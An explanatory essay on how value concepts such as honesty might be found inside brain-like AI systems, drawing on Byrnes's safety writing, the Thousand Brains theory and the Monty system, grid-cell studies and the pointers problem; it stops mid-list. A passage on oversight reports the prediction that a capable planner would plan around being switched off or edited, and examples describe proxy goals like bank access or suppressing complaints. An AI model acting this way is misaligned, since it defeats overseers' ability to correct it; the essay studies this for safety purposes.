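# Locating Human Value Concepts in Brain-Like AI Systems

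## Brain-like AI and why its concepts would have to be found

Brain-like AI is artificial intelligence that learns by the same principles the brain uses to learn within a lifetime, especially those of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain. Nobody has built a general-purpose system of this kind, though some researchers expect one and others are working towards it. Suppose one is built, and it learns to predict people well by spending a long time watching them and acting alongside them. It can predict that a salesman will slightly mislead a buyer about a used car and that a friend will admit to breaking a vase. Its designers now want it to care about honesty, but its memory consists of billions of connection strengths, with no entry labeled "honesty".

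The system very probably contains a concept of honest dealing. A concept here is a reusable pattern of activity that stands for something, and a system could hardly predict both the salesman and the friend without such a pattern for honest dealing. But programmers didn't put it there, so they don't know where it is or whether it matches what people mean by "honest".

### Two lines of research

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to neuroscience, takes a sensorimotor view of intelligence, in which a brain learns what things are by moving and noting how its sensations change. He holds that the cortex does this in many thousands of small, similar units called cortical columns. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of his work, is building software based on this design.

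Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, writes about how to prepare for brain-like AI. He is not trying to build it, but he thinks others may succeed. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), he wishes that people would stop working out the brain's learning algorithms until safety research has made much more progress. His series on "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities) describes the brain as a form of model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions lead to reward. It is model-based when the learner also predicts the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. According to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), no one has yet invented the brain's particular variant of this method.

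What follows relies mainly on three terms from this picture, which one example can explain. A woman eats a kind of cake that she likes very much. Two years later, she walks past a bakery.

Her *world-model* is the learned structure she uses to predict what she will sense and what her actions will do. It leads her to expect that this shop sells that cake, that money will get her a slice, and that the slice will taste of almonds and cream. Her *reward function* is the fixed rule that scores what happens to her and so drives her learning. Here, it gives a high score when she is hungry and tastes something sweet and rich, but it doesn't refer to bakeries. *Valence* is the learned score of how appealing a thought or plan is. The thought "I'll go in and buy a slice" appeals to her before she tastes anything, because earlier rewards have taught her brain to score such thoughts highly. In the introduction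 to his *Valence series* (2023), Byrnes writes that the brain discards a thought with negative valence and looks for another, while a thought with positive valence feels motivating. Saying that such a system "wants" something is shorthand for saying that thoughts of getting it score well, so the system keeps them and acts on them.

Readers who know reinforcement learning will recognise the difference between reward and value. In the textbook version, the value of a situation *s* is the total reward that the learner can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

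V(*s*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …]

Here each *r* is a reward set by the fixed rule, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and E is an average over what may happen. The programmer writes the rule for *r*, and the system has to learn V. Valence corresponds roughly to V, but on Byrnes's account a brain scores thoughts as well as outward situations, and its innate circuits can override the learned estimate.

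In *Valence & Normativity*, another part of the same series, Byrnes argues that when a person likes the moon, the brain has learned a rule of thumb that raises the valence of a thought whenever the concept "moon" is active in the world-model. The person, however, feels that the appeal belongs to the moon itself. If Byrnes is right, a system that cares about honesty would likewise have a learned score that responds to its own honesty concept. A designer who wants to bring that about directly has to know which of the system's concepts is the honesty concept.

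### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The *Learning Subsystem* learns from scratch, which means it starts with no useful knowledge of the world and gets all of it from experience. He includes the cortex, the striatum, the cerebellum, the hippocampus and much of the amygdala, which together make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The *Steering Subsystem*, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, has innate circuits that supply rewards and reactions. Other scientists dispute whether the cortex starts out so empty, but an AI system that begins from random numbers does start without knowledge of the world.

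*Two subsystems* (revised 2026) compares squirrels with humans. Their cortexes run broadly similar learning algorithms, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to seek their neighbours' approval. Byrnes claims that much of this difference comes from what the Steering Subsystem rewards. The Steering Subsystem can also produce behaviour without any learning. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away.

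The Steering Subsystem lacks access to learned concepts. Concepts such as debt, popularity and soy sauce form in the Learning Subsystem during a person's life, so the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them. As Byrnes remarks, evolution would have favored giving "have many descendants" a strong positive valence, but the genome had no way to identify that concept in the brain, and some people never form it.

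A programmer is in the same position. The source code of a brain-like system would have a slot for the reward function, and the programmer could write anything there that a computer can evaluate. Rewarding a rising bank balance takes one line because the balance is a number the code can look up. Honesty is at best a pattern somewhere in the system's world-model, which does not exist yet when the programmer writes the reward function and may not contain that pattern early in training.

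Hawkins accepts a very similar division of the brain but draws a much less worrying conclusion from it. As Byrnes reports his argument, the cortex by itself only learns a model of the world, and a model has no more goals than a map does. Greed and the urge to survive come from older parts of the brain, which Hawkins does not propose to copy. Byrnes grants nearly all of this but objects that nobody plans to build only a world-model. A system that gets things done also needs something in the steering role, and the system's safety depends on what that is. This objection seems right, but part of Hawkins's argument is still useful. If a world-model has no goals of its own, it can contain a perfectly good concept of honesty that has no effect on what the system tries to do.

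High-functioning sociopaths, an example Byrnes gives, are a rough demonstration that a person can have a value concept without being motivated by it. They can answer questions about what is just or honourable as well as anyone, but the answers don't move them.

### Two purposes of locating a concept

Because having a concept and caring about it can come apart, there are two different reasons to go looking for one.

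A designer may want to make the concept a goal. In the opening case, the designer would find the pattern that stands for honesty and arrange for the system's valence to rise when its plans are honest. The search succeeds if the designer finds that one pattern and can connect something to it.

An overseer may instead want to find out what the system already values. This requires a wider search, which starts from the valence and looks for any concepts that raise or lower it. It may turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for. A system whose reward is a rising bank balance might come to value profitable trade, the number on the screen, or access to the bank's computers. All three would fit the same training history until a situation arose in which they led to different actions.

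Developers currently oversee an agent largely by watching what it does. They train it, see how it behaves, and change the reward or the training environment if they dislike the result. Byrnes expects this loop to work well for a good while and then fail abruptly. Once a system plans well enough to foresee that its programmers will switch it off or edit it for certain behaviour, that prospect becomes one more obstacle to plan around, and good conduct stops being evidence of good motives. This is a prediction about systems that do not exist, but if it is even partly right, an overseer cannot achieve the second purpose by watching behaviour alone.

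*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* is optimistic about how much people could read from inside an AI system. It imagines tools that would let people see what a system knows and add or remove concepts. It also suggests that world-models may store their contents in a consistent format, so that deciphering the format would make the whole model readable at once. Byrnes gives four reasons for doubt. Some of what a system learns may be impossible to describe, like the knack of a charismatic salesman. Even if people can carefully decipher one entry, there are millions. The system also keeps learning, so the analysis goes out of date. Finally, a firm that keeps pausing its system for inspection may lose to a competitor that does not.

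These doubts are a bigger problem for oversight than for design. A designer who needs only the honesty concept can leave millions of other entries undeciphered, but an overseer who wants to rule out unwelcome motives has to decipher them, or at least know which ones are relevant to valence. Continual learning is a problem for both, since a concept found in March may have shifted by June. Byrnes rejects the idea that inspecting a system's internals makes the rest of the safety problem go away, but he does not reject inspection itself.

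One of the research programmes he recommends in the 2026 revision would make the first search unnecessary if it succeeded. "Reward function design" studies which reward functions would lead a learning system to develop the motives its designers intend. People who come to care about honesty do so without anyone finding the concept in their brains, and a good enough reward function might do the same for a machine. The designers would still want to confirm that it had worked, so the second purpose would remain.

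### Evidence in the absence of a brain-like system

As of October 2026, no general brain-like system exists on which to test these ideas. The leading AI systems are large language models, which are first trained to continue human-written text. An essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine *Asterisk* notes that developers do use model-based reinforcement learning, but for game playing and robotics, and that no current AI learns continuously in the full sense. Whether the brain-like route will matter is disputed. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that a world-model will form inside a conventional network given enough video, simulation and text, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thinks this requires an entirely new design. The *Asterisk* essay acknowledges that Byrnes's account has little relevance to AI safety if language models prove sufficient for general intelligence.

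Evidence about finding value concepts therefore has to come from stand-ins, and there are three.

Brains are the only general intelligences available for study, and they combine learned concepts with innate rewards. A young songbird memorises its tutor's song and practises thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to the remembered song or strays from it. So a reward signal can depend on something the animal has learned. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal. Researchers have also traced circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company. These findings support the general division into learning and steering, but they come from animals and involve drives much simpler than a regard for honesty. The *Asterisk* essay describes the details of Byrnes's theory as far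 from validated. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an article in The Transmitter, argues that neuroscientists' long experience with complex biological networks can help to verify artificial ones. It also concedes that much of the cognition most relevant to safety, such as how people simulate one another's minds, remains poorly understood.

The builders of a small brain-inspired system know what it has encountered and can inspect every part of it, so they can check whether a pattern that seems to stand for a cup really does. Researchers can use such systems to show that a proposed mechanism works and to examine the concepts it forms. But a system that has encountered only cups and staplers has had no occasion to form a concept of honesty, and success with objects is weak evidence about concepts that involve intentions and promises.

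Most experiments on abstract concepts use conventional neural networks, especially language models. These models have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about honesty, and researchers can record every number inside them, change some, and run the same case again, which neuroscientists cannot do with a person. As with brain-like AI, training starts from random values and produces a structure without labels, so the concepts have to be found.

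It is less clear how far results from these networks carry over to brain-like systems. Byrnes holds that the two are "profoundly different algorithm classes". He argues that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, which also explains why they mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way, and he expects no such help from a system that learns by reward and planning. Developers now add a good deal of reinforcement learning after the imitation stage, so the contrast may be less stark than he makes it. His argument is also more about where motives come from than about how a network stores what it knows. There is therefore some reason to expect a method that detects an unlabelled concept in a language model to work elsewhere, but much less reason to expect a finding about what makes the model act honestly to carry over. Even detection might be harder in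 a brain-like system. A language model takes in and produces the word "honest", which gives an experimenter somewhere to start, but a system that learned about people by watching them might have the concept long before it had the word.

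## How a cortex-inspired system forms concepts from sensing and moving

Jeff Hawkins and his colleagues developed the Thousand Brains theory, a detailed proposal for how the cortex forms concepts. It starts with objects a finger can touch, such as a coffee cup. Their software learns household objects in roughly the way the theory describes. They also conjecture that people store ideas about society and mathematics in the same way, but there is much less evidence for this.

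### What a cortical column does

Hawkins took the idea of repeated cortical columns from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who argued that regions of the cortex do different jobs mainly because they receive different inputs. Mountcastle's argument left open what a column does. Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019) proposed in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* that every column learns models of whole objects.

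This contradicts the more common view, in which the first cortical region detects simple features such as edges, the next combines them into more complex features, and neurons respond to complete objects only after several such steps. A column that receives input from one fingertip never feels a whole cup at once. The proposed explanation for how it can still learn the cup is that the finger moves and the column keeps track of the finger's location.

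The column does this in a *reference frame*, a coordinate system attached to the object. The rim of the cup keeps the same coordinates when someone carries the cup to another room or turns it upside down. When the fingertip feels a rounded edge, the column links "rounded edge" to the fingertip's location on the cup. When the finger moves, the column receives a copy of the motor command and uses it to work out the new location from the old one, much as a sailor without landmarks works out the ship's position from its speed and heading. The column then links what the fingertip feels next to the new location. After enough movements, the column has a map of the cup. From then on, each time the finger moves, the column predicts that it will feel whatever feature is stored at the new location.

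*The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) assigns these jobs to different layers of the column. One layer represents the feature and a deeper layer represents the location, and activity in both changes whenever the finger moves. A third layer pools many pairs of feature and location, and its activity stays the same as long as the finger is on the same object. The theory proposes that this stable activity is the concept of the cup.

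Recognition is harder than learning because the column does not start with a location. *Locations in the Neocortex* (Lewis, Purdy and colleagues, 2019) describes a model in which the first touch activates every stored location, on any known object, that matches what the finger feels. The next movement shifts all these candidate locations together, and the next touch eliminates those that predicted a different sensation.

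Neurons that could encode such locations exist, though researchers first found them tracking where an animal is in a room. These neurons, called grid cells, are in the entorhinal cortex, a region closely tied to the hippocampus. Each cell fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. It keeps firing this way in the dark, so the animal's own movements must be updating it. A group of grid cells with the same spacing cannot identify a place by itself because its pattern repeats, but several groups with different spacings can. If each group distinguishes 20 positions before repeating, ten groups together distinguish about 20¹⁰, or roughly ten trillion.

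Hawkins and colleagues propose that every column has cells of this type, which track a fingertip on a cup instead of a rat in a room. In 2019 they had little evidence for this: signs of grid-like activity in scans of the human prefrontal and parietal cortex, recordings from single cells in the human frontal cortex, and a report of such cells in the area of rat cortex that handles touch. *Generalized Simultaneous Localization and Mapping (G-SLAM) as unification framework*, a paper from outside the group, calls the idea "not unreasonable", partly because the hippocampal system is made of cortical tissue. But it adds that a small module could build coherent maps of this kind only if it can act and learn independently enough of its neighbours. Nobody has established that a single column has this independence.

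Few objects need to be learned point by point. A coffee cup with a company logo combines two things the person already knows, so the theory needs only one extra item, a displacement that converts any location on the cup into the matching location on the logo. The letters are already part of the learned logo. A stapler works the same way, except that the displacement between its top and its base changes as it opens, so the column can learn "opening" as a sequence of displacements. In the 2025 version of the theory, the connections that run up and down the cortical hierarchy build such compounds. For example, a bicycle is an arrangement of wheels, frame and pedals, and a wheel is an arrangement of tyre, rim and spokes. If abstract concepts have a place in the theory at all, they would presumably be compounds too, many levels up.

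### A cup, a bowl and a can

A small example shows how much the locations matter. Suppose a column has learned three objects, each as three features. Each feature's coordinates give its distance in centimetres from the centre of the base, first outwards and then up. To keep the arithmetic simple, the objects always stand upright, and the cup's handle is always on the side that the finger explores.

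| Object | Rim | Smooth wall | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | (4, 9) | (4, 2) | handle at (4, 5) |
| Bowl | (8, 6) | (6, 3) | flat foot at (3, 0) |
| Can | (3, 10) | (3, 6) | flat lid at (0, 10) |

The finger touches a rim. All three objects have one, so the column has three candidates. The finger then moves four centimetres straight down, and the column adds (0, −4) to each candidate:

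- On the cup, (4, 9) becomes (4, 5), where the column expects a handle.
- On the bowl, (8, 6) becomes (8, 2), where it expects nothing, because the bowl has curved inwards.
- On the can, (3, 10) becomes (3, 6), where it expects smooth wall.

The finger feels a smooth wall, so the object must be the can. On the cup it would have felt a handle there, and on the bowl it would have felt only air. A system that only listed the features it had felt still couldn't identify the object, because all three objects have a rim and a smooth wall.

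Objects can also be rotated. A cup with its handle at the back would also have smooth wall at (4, 5), so the finger would need another movement to rule the cup out. The column therefore has to account for rotations as well as objects and locations, and the number of candidates grows quickly.

A second finger could replace the movement. If it rests four centimetres below the first and feels smooth wall, its own column has three candidates: (4, 2) on the cup, (6, 3) on the bowl and (3, 6) on the can. Exchanging only the names of objects would not help the two columns rule any out, because both lists contain all three. But the first column can add the distance between the fingers to its own candidates. That puts the second finger at (4, 5) if the object is a cup, at (8, 2) if it is a bowl and at (3, 6) if it is a can. Only the location on the can matches the second column's list, so the columns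 settle on the can without either finger moving.

The theory calls this exchange *voting*, which Hawkins and colleagues describe in the cortex as a set of learned links between the layers that represent objects. These links strengthen between columns that often sense the same object at the same time. A column driven by the eyes can vote with one driven by the fingers, since neither has to pass on its sensory input. On this account, the brain has hundreds and probably thousands of models of a cup, which is where the theory gets its name. Each is learned from a different patch of skin or retina. A designer looking for one concept in an AI system built this way might therefore find many partial copies of it.

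### Monty, the first implementation

*The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes a working program called Monty, named after Mountcastle. Monty follows the theory's main principles but is not designed to imitate neurons. It models objects as explicit sets of points in three-dimensional space. The developers chose this format partly because it is easy to inspect, and they may later replace it with one that is more like grid cells and harder to follow.

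Monty has three kinds of parts. A *sensor module* turns raw input, such as a small camera image with depth, into a description of one spot on a surface. A *learning module* plays the part of a cortical column, which means that it builds object models and uses them for recognition. The *motor system* moves the sensors. All three exchange messages in one format, the Cortical Messaging Protocol. The core of a message is

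φ = {*x*, *R*, *n*}

where *x* is the location of the spot relative to the body, *R* is the orientation of the surface there, and *n* stands for optional extras such as colour. A message also carries a confidence rating and the identity of its sender. It never carries an object model. When one module has recognised a tyre, it can tell another module "tyre, here, at this angle", and the second module can use the tyre as a feature in its own model of a car without learning what a tyre looks like.

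During recognition a learning module keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each one combines an object, a rotation *Q* of that object, a location *x* on it and an evidence score. When the sensor moves by *v*, the module updates every location:

*x*(new) = *x*(old) + *Q*⁻¹*v*

The factor *Q*⁻¹ converts the movement into the object's own coordinates, so a movement down an upside-down can becomes a movement up the can. The module then compares what it senses with what it has stored near the new location. In the 2024 version, the match in shape changes the score by −1 to +1, and a hypothesis that lands where the model has no points loses a full point. Colour and similar features can add up to one point but never subtract any, because a blue mug is still a mug even if the module learned on a red one. Unlike the column in the worked example, Monty doesn't drop a failed hypothesis at once. The hypothesis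 falls behind in score, and the module stops when one hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin or when the module runs out of steps.

The module can also choose where to look next. If its best guess is a mug and its second guess is a can of soup, it overlays the two models and finds the point on the mug that lies farthest from anything on the can. That point is on the handle, so the module sends its location to the motor system, which can move the sensor there without any information about mugs.

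How an object gets its identifier depends on the training. With supervision, the experimenter supplies the object's name and orientation, and the module stores what it senses under that name. Without supervision, the module first tries to recognise the object. If it succeeds, it adds the new observations to its existing model of that object. If no stored object fits, it explores a little longer and creates a new model with a new identifier. The researchers keep a separate list matching these models to the real objects, but they use it only to score Monty's performance, and the module has no access to it.

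In the unsupervised case, the identifier works inside the system, where other modules can build on it and vote on it, but an outsider can't tell from it that the object is a mug. The procedure also doesn't guarantee that Monty divides up the world as people do. It could merge two similar cups into one model, or store one cup as two because it sensed the front first and the back later. An experimenter can spot this with cups by comparing the models against a list of the real objects, but there is no such list for a concept like fairness.

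### What Monty has learned so far

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on 77 common household objects, including a mug, a fork and a sugar box. Each object appeared alone in a simulator, and Monty sensed it only through a 64-by-64-pixel patch covering a small part of the surface. In training, which was supervised, Monty explored every object in 14 orientations, corresponding to the six faces and eight corners of a cube. It was given each object's name and orientation in training but had to supply both in the test. Random guessing would give the right name 1.3% of the time.

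| Test condition | Correct object | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Orientations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Same, with noise added to the sensor readings | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| Same, with every surface turned bright blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise included random errors in the sensed locations, with a standard deviation of two millimetres. Monty had not encountered noise or strange colours in training. The last row is the most informative because it shows that Monty could name nearly three-quarters of the objects by shape alone. Part of the fall from 88% probably comes from a flaw that Clay and colleagues had already pointed out. Colour can raise an object's score but never lower it, so in this condition any object that Monty had stored as blue got a bonus, even if it was the wrong one.

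To see which wrong answers came close, the researchers also compared the evidence scores that Monty gave to each of ten selected objects while it explored the others. The objects fell into groups that match the human categories of cutlery, boxes and cups. A yellow cup was far from the yellow sugar box despite their shared colour. This grouping is the closest the experiments come to a general concept, but it falls short of one because Monty learned each mug and cup as a separate object, and nobody tested whether it would recognise a new cup as a cup.

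Movement and voting both helped, as the theory predicts. In a version of Monty that follows surfaces like a fingertip, choosing informative places to sense raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. Adding more learning modules that voted with each other reduced the number of steps considerably but left accuracy about the same.

The researchers compared Monty with *vision transformers*, a standard type of neural network that takes in a whole image at once. They left out the noise and held Monty's camera at a fixed point, so neither system could look round the back of an object. After one view of each object, Monty named about 50% correctly, against about 30% for a transformer trained from scratch. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. A transformer first trained on 14 million other images named objects about as well as Monty but was much worse at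 judging their orientation. When the objects arrived one at a time, Monty kept nearly all it had learned, while the pretrained transformer overwrote its earlier knowledge. Monty changes only the points it is currently sensing, whereas each round of training adjusts connections throughout the transformer.

The researchers estimate that training Monty took 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations than training the pretrained transformer. Most of that gap comes from pretraining on 14 million images, which a developer does once and can then draw on for many uses. The transformer trained from scratch is a fairer comparison, and Monty's training still took far fewer operations, though the paper prints the factor as "34,0000", so it is either 34,000 or 340,000. Monty is less efficient in use than in training, because the computation needed for recognition grows in proportion to the number of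 objects it knows.

Leadholm and colleagues rightly avoid claiming that Monty is the better system overall. Monty starts with no objects in memory, but its designers gave it three-dimensional space, the rules for moving and rotating within it, and formulas for extracting the direction and curvature of a surface. The transformer had to learn whatever it needed of this from examples. A system with built-in geometry should do well on rigid objects, and the results confirm that Monty does. They are much weaker evidence of how it would do on subjects whose geometry nobody knows.

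### Abstract ideas as locations

In the theory's boldest claim, Hawkins and colleagues argue that the regions responsible for high-level thought must also work with locations, because the circuitry is so similar across the cortex. An abstract idea would then have a location in a reference frame, as a handle has a location on a cup, and thinking would be a kind of movement between locations.

A family tree, an example from Clay and colleagues, shows what this could mean. The people are the locations and "mother of" is a movement. Someone who has learned the tree can start at any person, make that movement twice, and predict who will be there, even if nobody has told her who that person's maternal grandmother is. This works the same way as predicting the handle from the rim, and it gives her knowledge that a list of facts about each relative would not.

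The coordinates of honest dealing are harder to identify. Two possible axes, invented here for illustration, are how far a statement departs from what the speaker believes and how much the listener relies on it. The salesman who glosses over a fault in the car would then be at one location and the friend who admits to breaking the vase at another, and imagining the salesman mentioning the fault would be a movement between regions. Monty's designers chose its axes, but a system that learned about honesty would have to discover its own. Clay and colleagues say only that the structure of such a space can "potentially be learned".

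The argument from similar circuitry is also weaker than it looks. Even if every column runs the same algorithm, that algorithm may do something more general than mapping, with maps of objects as one product. To decide between these possibilities, researchers would have to study brain activity while people think about abstract things.

### Evidence from human brains

Psychologists have long suspected that people use mental maps for more than navigation. In *Map-Like Representations of an Abstract Conceptual Space in the Human Brain*, Bokeria, Henson and Mok (2021) trace the idea to Edward Tolman's "cognitive maps" and explain that it is appealing because a single mechanism might underlie navigation, category learning and learning from reward.

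The best-known test is an experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues in 2016. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes how they made up a "bird space" with two dimensions, the length of a bird's neck and the length of its legs. Every possible bird is a point in this space. A bird that gradually changes shape traces a line through it, and the ratio of the change in neck length to the change in leg length sets the line's direction. Participants first learned to associate a few of the points with Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they navigated the space without seeing anything that looked like a place. They watched a bird change for one second, imagined it changing in the same way for four more, and then chose the symbol it would have reached.

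A scanner cannot pick out single grid cells, so researchers look for signs of their triangular lattice. The lattice looks the same after a 60° turn, so a population of grid cells should respond alike to directions 60° apart. One common method, described in *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations*, relies on the brain's response weakening when it is repeated. A movement at 90° should therefore produce a weaker signal after a movement at 30°, which is 60° away, than after one at 0°, which does not match the lattice's 60° symmetry. Constantinescu and colleagues reported a six-fold pattern of this general kind for the birds, and other groups have since reported it for further abstract spaces. In animals, where researchers can record from the cells directly, entorhinal neurons also tile abstract task spaces. *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive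 maps* cites studies in rodents and monkeys in which the space consisted of visual landmarks or the pitch of a sound.

Later studies have not always found the six-fold pattern in spaces of concepts. The vowel study found neural dynamics that were not hexagonal, as its title states. *The neural representation of absolute direction during mental navigation in conceptual spaces* reports an experiment in which people compared the meanings of words. It found a code for direction in several areas outside the entorhinal cortex. Those areas responded less when people travelled in the same direction again, with no sign of the 60° rule. This result supports the idea that thinking about meanings involves something like movement, but it does not support grid cells as the explanation.

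Timing is another difficulty. In the study of the parietal code, when people applied what they had learned to a new situation, the grid-like code rotated to fit the new map but lagged behind the change in behaviour. This suggests that the code did not make the fast transfer possible, although it might still help to consolidate it.

The experiment closest to human values is in *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space*. Participants formed impressions of avatars that differed in two ways, then chose which they would prefer to cooperate with in the future. The researchers found some grid-like activity in the entorhinal cortex and a prefrontal region, but they call this evidence "incomplete". In an exploratory analysis, the six-fold signal was more consistent in people whose choices depended more on the distance between two avatars. The researchers compare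 this with a study that found similar results after training people on the rankings of 16 individuals by competence and popularity.

*Mental search of concepts* reports that the grid-like signal changed near the concept participants were searching for, as rodents' maps of a room change near a reward location. A system's concept map might therefore look different depending on which goal the system is pursuing when someone reads the map.

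Together, these studies make it likely that the human brain can arrange some abstract material on a map and use that map to make choices. They are far from establishing the full conjecture. In the bird and avatar experiments, the researchers chose two dimensions and taught people to use them, but no one gives children a set of dimensions for fairness. The signals come mostly from the entorhinal cortex and a few other areas, so they do not show that every column keeps its own reference frame. A scanner also averages over many neurons, so a weak six-fold pattern could have other explanations.

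### The gap before social concepts, and a rival account

Nobody has yet shown a system built on the Thousand Brains theory learning a social or moral concept. Leadholm and colleagues say their experiments left out objects that move or behave, compound objects, actions that change the world, and learning without supervision. The developers do aim to support abstract concepts, language and models of other people's minds. A concept of honesty would need most of these at once, because it involves people's actions, their beliefs and what they tell each other.

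Other brain-inspired accounts don't use coordinates. They treat the cortex, or a large part of it, as one network that keeps predicting its next input and adjusts its connections whenever it is wrong. A concept forms in such a network because it improves the predictions. For example, a concept of honesty would help a system predict what a salesman or a friend will do. These accounts make it easier to see how such a concept could arise, because the method isn't tied to physical space.

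In both accounts, prediction drives learning, and a large predictive network might well come to organise some of its knowledge as maps. The accounts differ in what the designer builds in and where a finished concept would be. In Monty, each module that has learned the mug stores its own set of points for it, and learning about bowls doesn't change those points, whereas in a single large network the pattern for one concept shares its connections with thousands of others. Hawkins and colleagues complain that in conventional image networks the representations of several objects become "highly entangled" when all of them are in view. Separate models seem easier to search, but they may not be easier to interpret, and so far the only concepts anyone has found in them are household objects.

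## What a concept of a human value is

Before researchers search a system for the concept of honesty, they have to decide what would count as finding it. They can't test whether the system has learned the concept by showing it an object, as they could with a cup.

A *value concept* is a concept of something people care about, such as honesty, fairness or flourishing. Suppose a world-model contains an internal quantity *h* that varies with the situation the system is considering. For *h* to be a concept of honesty, it should be high when the person in that situation acts honestly and low when they do not. The system should also use the same *h* for salesmen, friends, witnesses and anyone else. The match between *h* and honesty can be better or worse, so a system may have only a rough concept of honesty.

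The definition has to allow for mistakes about the facts. A woman with a good concept of honesty can still think a swindler is honest when he sells her a car with a hidden fault. She will correct her judgment once she learns that he knew about the fault. A fair test of *h* therefore uses situations in which the system knows the relevant facts, including what the people involved believe and intend.

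### Four things that are easy to mistake for the concept

Honesty usually occurs together with the word for it, its outward signs, the approval of other people, and the wish to be honest. A search for honesty could easily find one of these instead. The table compares honesty with the first three in some invented cases.

| Case | Honest? | Someone says "honest"? | Speaker looks sincere? | Listener is satisfied? |
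|---|---|---|---|---|
| A salesman points out a fault, and the buyer thanks him | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A salesman denies the fault but blushes, and the buyer walks out | no | no | no | no |
| A salesman calls himself honest and calmly hides the fault, and the buyer never finds out | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A nervous witness tells the truth, and the court disbelieves her | yes | no | no | no |

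In the first two cases, honesty, a sincere look and a satisfied listener all occur together. A system that had seen only cases like these could have formed a concept of any of the three, and its behaviour would not show which until it was tested on a case like the third or fourth.

The word matches honesty in only one of the four cases. A pattern that responds to the word would be active when the swindler describes himself and inactive when the witness testifies. People can also have the concept without the word, as when a small child resents being tricked but can't yet say what was wrong.

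Outward signs include what people say about themselves. Suppose a factory fires workers who complain, and every worker then says in a survey that life is going wonderfully. A system whose concept of flourishing was "people say they are flourishing" would count these workers as flourishing. If the system also valued that concept, it would have a reason to make complaining even riskier.

Approval depends on what other people find out. Being honest and never being caught lying require the same behaviour when lies are likely to be discovered, but not when they aren't. Some evidence suggests that brains encode a person's own attitudes and other people's in overlapping ways. Welborn, Dieffenbach and Lieberman (2023), in *Default egocentrism*, scanned people while they assessed their own and others' positions on social and political issues. Shared patterns of activity encoded support for an issue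 in both cases, and the overlap was greater in people who thought others agreed with them. Someone who found such a pattern might be able to tell that a person was thinking about support for a policy, but not whose support.

Understanding a concept is also separate from wanting what it describes. A landlord may understand fairness well enough to predict which rent increases his tenants will accept and which will make them feel cheated, and he may use this to set the rent just below the point where they would feel cheated. Unfairness makes a plan less appealing to him only if he expects it to cause trouble. In Byrnes's terms, the concept of fairness is in the landlord's world-model but has no valence of its own.

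### How honesty differs from a cup

Monty can name most household objects by their shape, but fairness has no shape. If two children receive equal slices of cake, the slices look the same whether the split was fair or was unfair because one child had baked the cake in return for a promised bigger slice.

Honesty also depends on what people believe. A woman who passes on a false rumour is not lying if she believes it. Honesty depends on custom too. An inflated opening price is an accepted part of bargaining in some markets, but the same claim about an item's worth could be deceptive in a shop with fixed prices. Some values depend on language, since people make promises mostly in words and learn much of what they know about fairness from arguments and stories. Others seem to depend partly on feelings such as shame or indignation.

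People disagree about the boundaries of even a simple concept like "cup". *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1973 study in which William Labov found that people drew the boundary between cups and bowls differently as height and width varied. They disagreed more about unusual examples than about typical ones. The same is probably true of honesty. Most people would agree that a salesman who denies a known fault is dishonest, but not everyone would say so of one who merely fails to mention it.

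Psychologists have several accounts of what a concept is, and what a search should find depends on which account is right. On the *prototype* account, a concept is a set of features that determines how typical an example is. Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* gives the example of a blackbird, which is closer to the prototypical bird than a penguin is. A typical lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to deceive. A true statement chosen to mislead has only the last of these features, so it is a less typical case. If this account is right, the search should find a pattern whose strength varies by degrees.

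On the *theory-based* account, which psychologists also call "theory theory", a concept gets its content from its place in a network of beliefs about how things work. A person's concept of honesty depends on what she thinks about memory, intention, trust and reputation. A designer who copied the honesty pattern into another system without the related beliefs would copy very little of the concept's content.

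*Grounded cognition* is the view that thinking with a concept partly re-creates the perceptions, movements and feelings that accompanied earlier experiences of it. On this view, thinking about betrayal partly revives the feeling of being betrayed. A system with a different body and different rewards might have only part of the human concept, or it might make the same predictions using a concept built from different components.

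These accounts can be compatible, and Scientific American notes that prototypes and theories probably both play a role in human thought. The theory-based account seems to explain honesty best, because a lie differs from a mistake in what the speaker believes. But the definition of a value concept does not depend on which account is right, because it concerns what the concept tracks, whatever the concept is made of.

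### The pointers problem

If a person's values depend on concepts inside her own head, it is not obvious how she could pass them on to a machine with different concepts. John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem*, sets out this difficulty for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. His argument has four premises:

1. People care about the world itself and not only about what they observe or believe. A woman whose brother went missing ten years ago wants him to be living happily, even if she will never find out.
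2. People divide up the world with their own world-models. Those models contain trees, cars and happy people, which a person infers from light and sound. Statisticians call such inferred quantities *latent variables*. Observations don't fully determine them, since a smiling face may hide misery.
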